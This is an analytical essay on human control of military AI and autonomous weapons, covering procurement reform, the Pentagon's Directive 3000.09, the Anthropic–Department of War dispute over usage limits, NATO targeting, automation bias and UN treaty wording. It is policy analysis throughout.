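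Delaying an update can also cause harm. Ukraine's experience suggests that an enemy can cancel out a technical advantage within months, and the update may correct an error that endangers civilians. Goussac and Boulanin propose that the contract specify when reviewers must re-examine the weapon and which documents the supplier must give them. The US Department of Defense's 2022 plan for responsible AI likewise called for standard contract terms on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens if a system cannot be used in line with the department's ethical principles.

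### Buying faster

Goussac and Boulanin mainly study what happens to these safeguards when states try to buy military AI quickly. They reviewed public statements, policy documents and research, held a closed workshop, and interviewed selected procurement officials and other experts. They also examined Ukraine, the United States and Britain, which they do not present as typical. This method is well suited to finding out what governments say they are doing, but less suited to finding out how often a procurement office skips a test or overrules a lawyer.

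Goussac and Boulanin give several reasons why states are hurrying to acquire military AI. The United States and China each see AI as central to their military rivalry, and other states have followed. Recent wars have persuaded armed forces that AI is useful, although Goussac and Boulanin caution that there is too little precise information to measure its effect. Technology companies also press for faster purchasing. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take weeks or months to develop. The F-35 fighter, by comparison, began as a concept in the mid-1990s and reached its first customers in 2011. The companies have a commercial interest in the argument, but AI development is much faster than traditional weapons procurement.

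Ukraine has changed its purchasing most radically, because it is fighting for survival and Russian jamming cuts the links to remotely piloted drones. Through Brave1, a state programme launched in 2023, military units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of the review are public. Direct buying removes some of the handovers in which a legal condition can be dropped. But it also leaves the choice to the people who most urgently want the weapon, and they may have little time to question the supplier's claims.

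The American Replicator initiative, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. To save time, officials used a type of agreement that falls outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. Britain has set maximum periods of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones, and prefers to deliver a minimum version quickly and improve it with experience. This approach is sensible for a radio, but an autonomous weapon may attack the wrong people while that experience is being gained. The risk depends largely on whether officials count reliable target recognition as part of the minimum.

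The pressure has not eased since Goussac and Boulanin published their report in February 2026. When US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November he issued a memo intended to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

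Goussac and Boulanin think faster procurement need not weaken safeguards. Closer contact with suppliers could lead officials to ask whether they need a product at all. Buying in repeated rounds gives more chances to refuse a product, provided it is clear who can do so. Demands for assurance could encourage ministries to invest in testing. But Goussac and Boulanin also warn that suppliers may use the closer contact to shape what the armed forces ask for, and that repeated rounds may blur who is responsible. They found little public information on how the three countries apply their commitments on responsible AI under the new timetables, so their optimism is mostly about what procurement reform could achieve.

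They recommend that states write their legal duties and AI commitments into purchasing rules, publish what they expect of suppliers, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. Publishing expectations would probably help suppliers most, since they could design for the requirements from the start. But publishing exact confidence thresholds might also help an enemy design decoys, so a ministry could publish the kinds of evidence it requires and keep the figures for each weapon secret.

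Slow procurement can endanger civilians. If a city needs an air defence system this year, five more years of testing would leave its residents exposed to missiles. This is a reason to approve some weapons on weaker evidence and to restrict their use more tightly until better evidence exists.

### The American senior review

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice, in addition to the standard weapons review (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The under secretaries of defence for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development. For the second approval, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

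The first approval comes when officials can still cancel the project cheaply, and the second when they have test results. This is a sensible response to the timing problem that weapons reviewers face. But if the armed forces buy a finished commercial product, the supplier has already made most of the choices that the first approval could have influenced.

The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), these include operator-supervised weapons that strike objects such as missiles to defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable, because these weapons have a narrow task and there is often no time for human approval. But a system like Patriot, used to protect a base from missiles,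 would probably qualify, and the two shootdowns of 2003 show that defensive weapons can still endanger people nearby.

It is also unclear how often the review takes place. In 2019, seven years after the directive began, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers, and noted that later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. As of 2019, the senior review itself had not stopped or changed any weapon, though the rule may have had an effect if officials avoided proposing weapons that would trigger it.

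The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for "urgent military need". Such a need is most likely to arise during a war, when the army is about to use the weapon and a mistake could kill people. Congress has since required the Pentagon by law to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it will last. Legislators can then object, though possibly after the weapon has been used, and the public may never hear of the waiver.

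A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The update was due in early September, but none appears to have been made public by late November, so the 2023 text is the latest available. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but each review is also an opportunity to loosen them.

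CSIS wants the new version to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would help because officials who approve a launcher and a recognition program separately may never consider what the two will do together. But commanders may still assemble a combination of sensors and launchers that no official anticipated, so the change would not fully solve the problem Sari raised.

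### When the supplier sets the limits

Suppliers can also restrict how customers use their products. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court over such a restriction.

According to an April 2026 order of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, the department began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024. Anthropic later refused to authorise their use for mass domestic surveillance or "lethal autonomous warfare". The company says in its court petition that it had agreed to drop all its other restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

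Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court's later opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

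The government did more than end a contract with Anthropic. President Trump and Hegseth also ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin of that court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one of two designations of the company as a risk and blocked the wider bans.

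The other designation rested on a different law and went to the D.C. Circuit, where a panel upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its own product is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

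The case is still open. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government urged the full court to refuse. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

The government's supporters have a reasonable argument about authority. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, objects that a vendor who keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can't remove a company's board the way they can a government, and a commander who relies on software needs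 to know it won't refuse a task halfway through an operation.

Sudden refusal is much more worrying when a limit appears without warning than when it is written into a contract, because a buyer who knows that a model is off limits for autonomous weapons can plan to use something else. The majority, however, was concerned about restrictions built into Claude as well as the contract dispute. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

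Anthropic objected partly on technical grounds, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. Weapons reviewers should want to see such evidence from a manufacturer, whatever the contract permits. A contract allowing "any lawful use" does not settle whether a particular use is lawful. If a model cannot tell soldiers from civilians in a given place, using it to select targets there may be an indiscriminate attack. Removing the supplier's limits makes the legal review and the commander's judgement more important, because little else would then prevent such a use.

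The restriction may also have had little effect on what the department was already doing. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If so, the two sides were arguing mostly about who could decide on future uses. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the definitions in Directive 3000.09 came up in the February dispute. If a contract took its definition of an autonomous weapon from the directive, the department could weaken the supplier's restriction by revising its own directive.

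So far, the dispute suggests that a supplier's limits last only as long as the buyer accepts them or cannot easily switch suppliers. An earlier case supports this. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew its contract, but the programme continued with other companies.

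A supplier that refuses to provide a weapon's software makes an unusual early decision. If the refusal prevents the weapon from being built, nobody has to judge its attacks. But if another company supplies the software, an officer will still have to judge each attack, perhaps using a product whose maker has said less about its weaknesses.

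## Mission planning, supervision and approval of attacks

An officer who knows a new weapon's limits still has to decide whether to use it, against what, and under which restrictions. She rarely decides alone, because planners, intelligence analysts, lawyers and senior commanders usually make many decisions before anyone fires. This gives defenders of early control a reason to doubt that the last person to act matters most.

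### From political guidance to a target

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO forces plan, supervise and approve attacks. Ekelhof attended targeting courses and war games and spoke to more than fifty practitioners, because it is hard to tell from written doctrine how people apply it.

Before targeting begins, NATO's governments decide to intervene and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which in practice overlap and repeat. The commander of the operation turns political aims into military tasks. Staff identify and check possible targets. Specialists match each target with a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves the targets and assigns them to units. The units plan and carry out the missions. Afterwards, staff assess the results.

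Identifying targets can be the longest part of planning an attack. Analysts study how an enemy system works to find the parts that matter. This may take months for an oil refinery. If they pick the wrong part, a strike could start a fire that endangers people living nearby. Other staff then check that the intelligence is correct and that attacking the target would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. Finally, a board of advisers, including lawyers, presents the target to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends it. Intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of this work. Software already helps with some tasks, such as estimating a bomb's effects.

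The process can fail at each step. Political aims may be too vague to guide anyone, and analysis done in peacetime may be out of date. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that busy staff can lose sight of their objectives and slide into "blind target servicing". Forces that run out of prepared targets, perhaps within days, may attack whatever appears.

*The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) pictures this process as an iceberg, with the strike as its visible tip. The Spanish edition, UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), lists the decisions below the surface, including the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, how and to what degree troops may use force. These rules may be stricter than the law but never looser. Political leaders also set a threshold for civilian casualties,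 above which an officer must ask a higher level for permission. This threshold determines who has to approve an attack, and UNIDIR warns against confusing it with proportionality.

Closer to the strike, planners consider how civilians usually move around the area, how the munition will fragment, whether the target might set off further explosions, and what to do if communications fail.

The iceberg is good evidence that much human judgement in ordinary warfare comes before the moment of attack. But it is weak evidence for control early in a weapon's life-cycle, because it starts with the political decision to intervene and leaves out research, design and procurement. Almost everything below the surface is a decision about a particular war, enemy or target.

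### The pilot who never sees the target

Ekelhof gives a detailed example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of heavy rain and thick cloud. Before take-off he receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended choice of bombs and a weather forecast. He flies within range of the compound, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, and he presses a switch. Satellite signals then guide the bombs.

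The pilot bombing the compound will probably never see it. He gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis, because he trusts the equipment that guides the bombs and the people who checked the target. Since many people share the important targeting decisions, Ekelhof would ask whether the armed forces as an organisation control them. She thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful control.

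This example challenges the view that the person at the trigger is the main safeguard. Civilians would be hardly any safer if an autonomous aircraft needed a similar pilot to press a similar switch.

But the pilot can do so little only because other people have examined this compound, know which building the bombs will hit, and have decided it is a lawful target. If planners instead send the heat-seeking aircraft over a road, nobody has examined the vehicle it will hit. That may be acceptable if the planners have good reason to believe that only enemy armour is using the road that night, but not if they know nothing about the traffic.

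Ekelhof's example is also favourable because the planners had time. When a target appears unexpectedly, the pilot may learn about it in flight and may not know what type of target it is. In self-defence there is no elaborate targeting process, so Ekelhof leaves defensive systems out of her analysis. Yet automatic missile defences, which armed forces have used for decades, are among the most established autonomous weapons, and their use involves the least of the planning that makes the pilot's small role acceptable.

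### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

A planner can restrict the use of an autonomous weapon in several ways, which Boulanin and colleagues sort into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment, and human supervision.

Limits on a weapon cover the type of target, the area, the duration, the effects of its munitions and what the weapon does if something goes wrong. Engineers and planners share this work. For example, an engineer has to make it possible to set a time limit, and the officer planning the mission chooses 20 minutes or two hours. The officer can also limit the number of attacks. An aircraft that carries four missiles but is allowed to fire only one can hit at most one wrong vehicle, though the limit doesn't make that attack more likely to be lawful.

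Limits on the environment keep the weapon and civilians apart. A navy can declare and enforce an exclusion zone, and an army can put up fences and warning signs, as armed forces already do around some minefields. But a sign does not help someone who can't read it or has nowhere else to go. Boulanin and colleagues stress that the user still has a duty to judge the attack when such measures are in place.

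Human supervision means that someone can watch the weapon and veto an attack or switch the weapon off. The supervisor needs up-to-date information and enough time to act on it. The communication link can delay signals by anything from milliseconds to minutes, so a supervisor who sees children approaching a target may press the abort button too late.

Supervision also takes more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate unmanned vehicles safely:

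people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The formula is a rule of thumb that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload (equipment the vehicle carries, such as a camera) and one safety officer. One aircraft with one payload needs three people, and ten such aircraft need 21. An army that hopes to have one operator supervise ten aircraft would fall far short of this. Better software might reduce the number, but the formula suggests that an army could promise "human supervision" with far fewer people than the task requires.

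The right combination of limits depends on the attack. The crew of a ship under fire from many missiles have little time to think, so they need tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. An enemy can make supervision impossible by jamming the link, so planners cannot rely on supervision alone. Boulanin and colleagues accept that the other limits may occasionally make supervision unnecessary in attacks on objects. They think those limits are unlikely to be enough in attacks on people, since a soldier may surrender at any moment. They would probably require human supervision or direct control in every attack on people.

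Designers contribute to all three kinds of limit, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for measures at the point of use. They reason that nobody can tell which combination of limits is adequate until they know the target, the place and the enemy.

### What a time limit buys

Suppose an officer confirms that an area is free of civilians and then launches a weapon. For illustration, assume that civilians have a 5 per cent chance of entering the area in any hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance that nobody enters in *t* hours is 0.95^*t*, so the chance that civilians enter at least once is

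1 − 0.95^*t*

| Length of mission | Chance that civilians enter at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% |
| 3 hours | 14% |
| 6 hours | 26% |
| 12 hours | 46% |
| 24 hours | 71% |

These are the chances that the officer's information becomes false. To kill someone, the weapon would also have to mistake the civilians for a target or strike something close to them.

A larger area raises the chance that civilians enter it, as a longer mission does. If the officer adds a second area of the same size, where civilians are equally likely to appear and do so independently, the chance that they enter at least one of the two within six hours is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 per cent. This is the same as for twelve hours over the original area, so halving the duration while doubling the area does not reduce that chance.

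Splitting one six-hour mission into six one-hour missions does not by itself reduce the 26 per cent either. The benefit comes from checking the area again before each launch. Suppose that civilians who enter the area stay there, and that the officer would detect them at the next check and cancel the remaining missions. With a single six-hour mission, civilians would spend an average of about 50 minutes in the area while the weapon was active. With hourly checks, the average falls to about eight minutes. If the officer relaunches without checking, it remains about 50 minutes. These averages include the missions in which nobody enters.

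A time limit also depends on an estimate that no engineer can supply. The 5 per cent might be right for a winter night, but on a market day the chance could be 40 per cent an hour, which would make a one-hour mission riskier than the six-hour mission in winter. An engineer can usefully limit missions to one hour, but the officer still has to know that it is market day.

Even a well-chosen time limit does not protect civilians who enter the target area before it expires, or determine whether destroying the target still justifies the expected harm.

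### Approval that adds little

Human approval just before an attack could in principle fill these gaps. In practice it often adds less than its supporters hope.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems from around the world. They also examined four kinds of system involved in disastrous mistakes: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the destruction of airliners over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. All these systems are weapons rather than advisory tools, although some need a person's approval before they fire.

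Bode and Watts found that as designers gave machines more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them. They call the operator's remaining role minimal but "impossibly complex". An operator who has had little to do for hours may suddenly have seconds to decide whether a symbol on a screen is a missile or an airliner. The machine works too fast and the task is too complicated for the operator to deliberate.

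The four detailed cases cannot show how often approval fails, because Bode and Watts chose systems that were already known to have failed. Operators may have prevented many other mistakes that never became public. The catalogue does not have this weakness, so it is better evidence that the operator's role has shrunk. Bode and Watts also argue that states have come to accept this smaller role as normal without saying so. That is plausible, but the catalogue lists technical features, which cannot establish what governments consider acceptable.

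Operators can also err by trusting a machine too little. The US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. If so, simply telling operators to be more sceptical is not a solution. More scepticism might have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, but the Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted their system more.

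### Testing automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or fail to act because the machine gave no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

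People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most knowledge. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how much people relied on the advice.

This suggests that a short course on AI could be worse than none if it gives officers confidence without teaching them when the software fails. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned, so the experiment does not show that training would move anyone along this curve. It also tested people in a setting where no lives depended on their answers.

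Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and relied on the algorithm more appropriately. This is encouraging, since some of them will command troops who use such tools. But fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training made the difference. The survey also took only about 12 minutes, so it cannot show how tired officers treat recommendations after reviewing many of them on a night shift.

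Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If software is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an officer reviews 50 a day, she will see a mistake about once every 20 days, so on most days checking will seem pointless. Good design and testing can therefore weaken the later approval that is supposed to catch the remaining errors.

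A more accurate program may still lead to fewer mistakes overall, even if officers catch fewer of its errors. Suppose one program is wrong in 10 per cent of its recommendations and officers catch half of the errors, so that just over 5 per cent of the approved recommendations are wrong. A better program is wrong in 1 per cent, and officers catch none of the errors. The second arrangement leads to far fewer mistakes, although the officers' approval no longer prevents any. This is the strongest argument for putting effort into design rather than approval, but the error rates include only the kinds of error that testers measured, not the danger to civilians beside a correctly identified tank.

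### Targeting tools in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Much of the recent argument about nominal approval concerns decision-support tools, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions, leaving a person to decide whether to attack. These tools are not autonomous weapons, but they show how approval works when software does most of the preceding analysis.

In Gaza, the Israeli army used two such tools, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. Press reports in 2024 claimed that reviewers of Lavender's output had only seconds for each decision. The army rejected the reports and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it could attack.

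Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under the rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote that relies on one news report, so it does not settle the matter. Even if they are right, commanders only decided in advance how much risk of misidentification to accept. Somebody still had to establish whether a particular man was a fighter and who was at home with him. The confidence level does not show how carefully reviewers did this, which is still the important question.

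Ukraine uses the software tools Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions. Their use in the war does not show whether officers question the recommendations they receive.

The American Maven Smart System combines data and analyses images to help identify targets. During the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to give senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Kahn and colleagues also report that, before 2026, an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

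If 20 people really handle as many targets as 2,000 did, they can spend only about a hundredth as much working time on each. But much of the earlier work may have consisted of copying coordinates between systems and searching through images, and saving that time would leave officers at least as much time for judgement as before. Judging whether approval was nominal requires knowing how many recommendations officers rejected, how long they took, and how often they were right. Kahn and colleagues give no such figures for any of the three wars, and describe the evidence on how armed forces interact with AI as limited.

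The difference between these tools and autonomous weapons can also become small. Boulanin and colleagues point out that if a person approves the machine's choice without scrutiny, a supposedly remote-controlled weapon may in effect be autonomous. A legal definition that depends on whether somebody presses a button would not count such a weapon as autonomous.

### What weak approval implies

People who agree that late approval is often weak draw different conclusions from it.

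Some, like Trabucco in the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*, would rather rely more on earlier safeguards than give up the speed of autonomy. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) argues that weapons which carry out targeting tasks without direct human input can be lawful in many situations, provided the state follows steps similar to NATO's. This is a good argument for doing some of the work earlier. If operators keep mistaking the same kind of aircraft for a missile, engineers can correct the profile once instead of relying on every tired operator to notice the mistake.

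Correcting problems in advance works only if they recur. Nobody can correct in advance for a family that will shelter under a particular bridge tonight. Roorda's conclusion also depends on people continuing to decide when and how to use the weapon under the conditions at the time, which is control in use. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) find a Dutch approach deeply problematic to the extent that it would leave a weapon free of human restraint after deployment, especially where civilians are present.

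Bode and Watts argue that operators who approve attacks need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. They also need a way to abort the attack. Armed forces could test operators in exercises by inserting false recommendations and counting how many they reject.

Good approval takes time, which the armed forces wanted to save. If an officer needs five minutes to check a recommendation, she can check 12 an hour. A program that produces 60 an hour would need five officers, or the army would have to discard 48 recommendations each hour. A ministry may be willing to pay for the extra officers when it plans strikes on buildings, but they would not help against a missile that arrives in 40 seconds. Bode and Watts themselves say that training is necessary but no cure-all, and that human control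 over complex systems will always have limits.

Armed forces should not use a weapon if nobody can supervise it properly and no earlier decision can make up for that. Bode and Watts want international law to make their conditions for operators binding on developers. This is most convincing for weapons that target people, since a person's status can change within seconds and the alternative is often simply to keep a human operator in direct control.

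The argument against using a weapon when its crew cannot properly judge each attack is less convincing for missile defence. A city that switches off an automatic interceptor for this reason may lose more civilians to incoming missiles than it would to the interceptor's mistakes. On the battlefield, an army without an autonomous anti-tank weapon might shell the whole road instead. Anyone who argues against using a weapon therefore has to compare it with what the army would do without it. A ban on autonomous weapons would also not cover decision-support tools, so an army could comply fully and still have officers approve hundreds of recommended targets a day while barely checking each one.

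## How life-cycle wording has been used in the UN talks

Governments also disagree about whether they must provide this kind of approval or may rely instead on safeguards earlier in a weapon's life-cycle. Since 2018, they have been trying in the UN talks to describe where human control takes place. The words they have chosen affect what a state can later claim to have done.

### Touchpoints, layers and stages

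Two working papers brought the life-cycle into the talks in 2018. The American paper held that people and machines should interact in ways that help weapons carry out what commanders and operators intend. On that view, control early in the life-cycle complements control over attacks, because a weapon can carry out a commander's intention only if the commander has one. But the paper rejected any fixed level of human judgement for all situations, which leaves open whether the commander must intend to destroy three particular tanks or could intend only to destroy enemy armour in a province.

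The British paper described "human-machine touchpoints", the points at which people can influence a weapon, both during its development and when forces choose and attack targets. Britain too treated early control as a complement to later control.

The group's chair that year made a diagram of the stages at which people can act, from political direction before development, through research, testing and deployment, to use and a review afterwards. The diagram supports neither view, because it does not show whether human control at one stage can make up for its absence at another.

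Australia's 2019 paper on its "system of control" described layers of control that began with law and design and continued through training and rules of engagement to the use of force. This comes closest to replacing control over attacks with earlier control, because if control belongs to the system as a whole, a state can argue that strong early layers compensate for a weak last one. But Australia presented the layers as working together, and several of them are orders for a particular operation, so its paper also treats early control as a complement to control over attacks.

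Later in 2019 the experts adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. One of them provides that human-machine interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life-cycle, and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with the law. This principle is compatible with both views. It doesn't specify a stage at which people must be involved, so a state could place nearly all the interaction in design and testing. But because the interaction should ensure lawful use, anyone who thinks the law requires a commander to judge each attack will interpret the principle as requiring that too.

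Later drafts called for human control "across" the life-cycle, which differs from control "at various stages". A state that tests a weapon well and then ignores how its officers use it has exercised control at some stages but not all. People on both sides of the debate use "life-cycle approach" to mean either version.

### How broad wording could excuse neglect

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and scholars, saw a danger in this language as early as March 2019. In a statement that Peter Asaro delivered to the experts, it welcomed the new interest in how armed forces plan attacks and applauded the British paper, while adding that it might not agree with every detail. But it warned that the complexity of military planning could become a "smoke screen" hiding the central question of whether people assess every target, its legitimacy and the proportionality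 of the force used.

Suppose a journalist asks a ministry whether people control its heat-seeking aircraft. The ministry replies that lawyers reviewed the aircraft, engineers tested them for two years and every operator passed a course. All of this may be true, and it counts as control under a broad life-cycle standard. But the ministry hasn't said who, if anyone, decided that the vehicles on a certain road were lawful targets, and the standard doesn't require it to.

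Broad wording has this effect when it counts many activities as control but requires no particular one. The phrase "context-appropriate" can make the effect worse, because the state that uses the weapon also decides what the context required.

An army pays for a legal review once and gets a document it can show to others, whereas careful judgement requires officers and time in every attack. An army short of money and time will therefore also be tempted to cut back on judgement, and a standard that treats review and judgement as interchangeable gives it no reason not to.

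ICRAC therefore supported a proposal from another expert panel, iPRAW, to separate control by design from control in use. Control by design concerns the weapon itself. ICRAC wanted weapons designed so that they could not operate without meaningful human control, and a ban on those that people could not sufficiently control. Control in use concerns what commanders and operators must do when they choose and attack targets.

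The proposal puts the two kinds of control under separate treaty headings, each with its own duties, so a state can't answer a question about one by citing the other. It also gives early control the important job of making later control hard to avoid. For example, engineers could build the aircraft so that it won't take off until an officer has entered an area and a time limit. The design can't force the officer to exercise judgment, though, because a hurried officer could accept the default values without thinking about them.

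ICRAC's own standard for control in use required that, for every attack, a commander or operator have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and a means of quickly calling off the attack. A crew defending a city against missiles that arrive within a minute could not meet this standard. ICRAC also said that states wanting genuine human control would not use autonomous weapons. A government that rejects both positions could still accept the two headings and put less demanding duties under the second.

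### The case for keeping the life-cycle

The ICRC shares much of ICRAC's concern about civilians but defends the draft's life-cycle requirements. In August 2026 it asked states to keep the requirements for testing in realistic and varied surroundings, and for adequately predictable and reliable target identification, which it considers essential to meaningful control. In the same paper it asked them to keep a separate paragraph requiring human judgement and control, with practical measures for commanders.

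The ICRC explained its view of the later duty at the experts' last session, from 31 August to 4 September, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This largely answers the charge of neglect, because a ministry cannot show control over a specific attack by producing a test certificate.

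Some governments want the life-cycle in the text because it gives them flexibility. Britain argued that focusing too narrowly on responsibility at one point in the life-cycle would overlook other forms of governance that help keep attacks lawful. Canada said that people could take the necessary actions before or during an attack and exercise control directly or indirectly, and that it did not see the listed measures as obligations that must all be met. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person probably couldn't intervene meaningfully.

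These are good reasons not to demand human approval of every shot, but they do not make early control sufficient. Britain itself pointed out that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires judgements about expected harm and military advantage, and Canada wanted people to determine how much control a situation calls for. The crew in Singapore's example would still have to decide when to switch the system on and find out what else is flying nearby.

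The United States, by contrast, has resisted wording that would require control at every stage of the life-cycle, as the Lieber Institute notes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, the American delegation called "context-appropriate human judgement and control" a new term that IHL does not require, and said states interpret such terms differently. It preferred to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures that help carry them out. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the United States suggested replacing human control with "good faith human judgement and care", and that many delegations objected.

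The Americans have a point that the phrase is vague. If every government can give it its own meaning, all of them can accept it without changing what they do, which is close to what ICRAC feared. But "care" does not solve this problem. Pakistan's delegate replied in September that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is the ability to act. A diligent commander could meet a duty of care even if she had no way to limit what the weapon did.

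### The dispute over who must determine what

The sharpest argument of the September session was about a sentence the chair had suggested. Under it, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use of the weapon would comply with IHL.

Israel objected that this might require a human determination for each use. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgement through system design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. He proposed allowing direct or indirect human control as long as the weapon's use will comply with IHL, but did not specify who determines compliance. He also wanted measures taken before use to count among the factors that shape human control. In his view, the text should require a lawful outcome and leave the process to states.

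This proposal goes further than any other in that debate towards making early control a substitute for control over attacks. It has some logic, since an officer filling in a form does not in itself make people near the target safer. But whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker expects beforehand. If nobody formed an expectation, it is hard to say in what sense the outcome was proportionate, even if no civilian was hurt. Israel's list also mixes early control with control in use, since a planner choosing tonight's search area is making a decision about an attack, while an engineer choosing a sensor is not.

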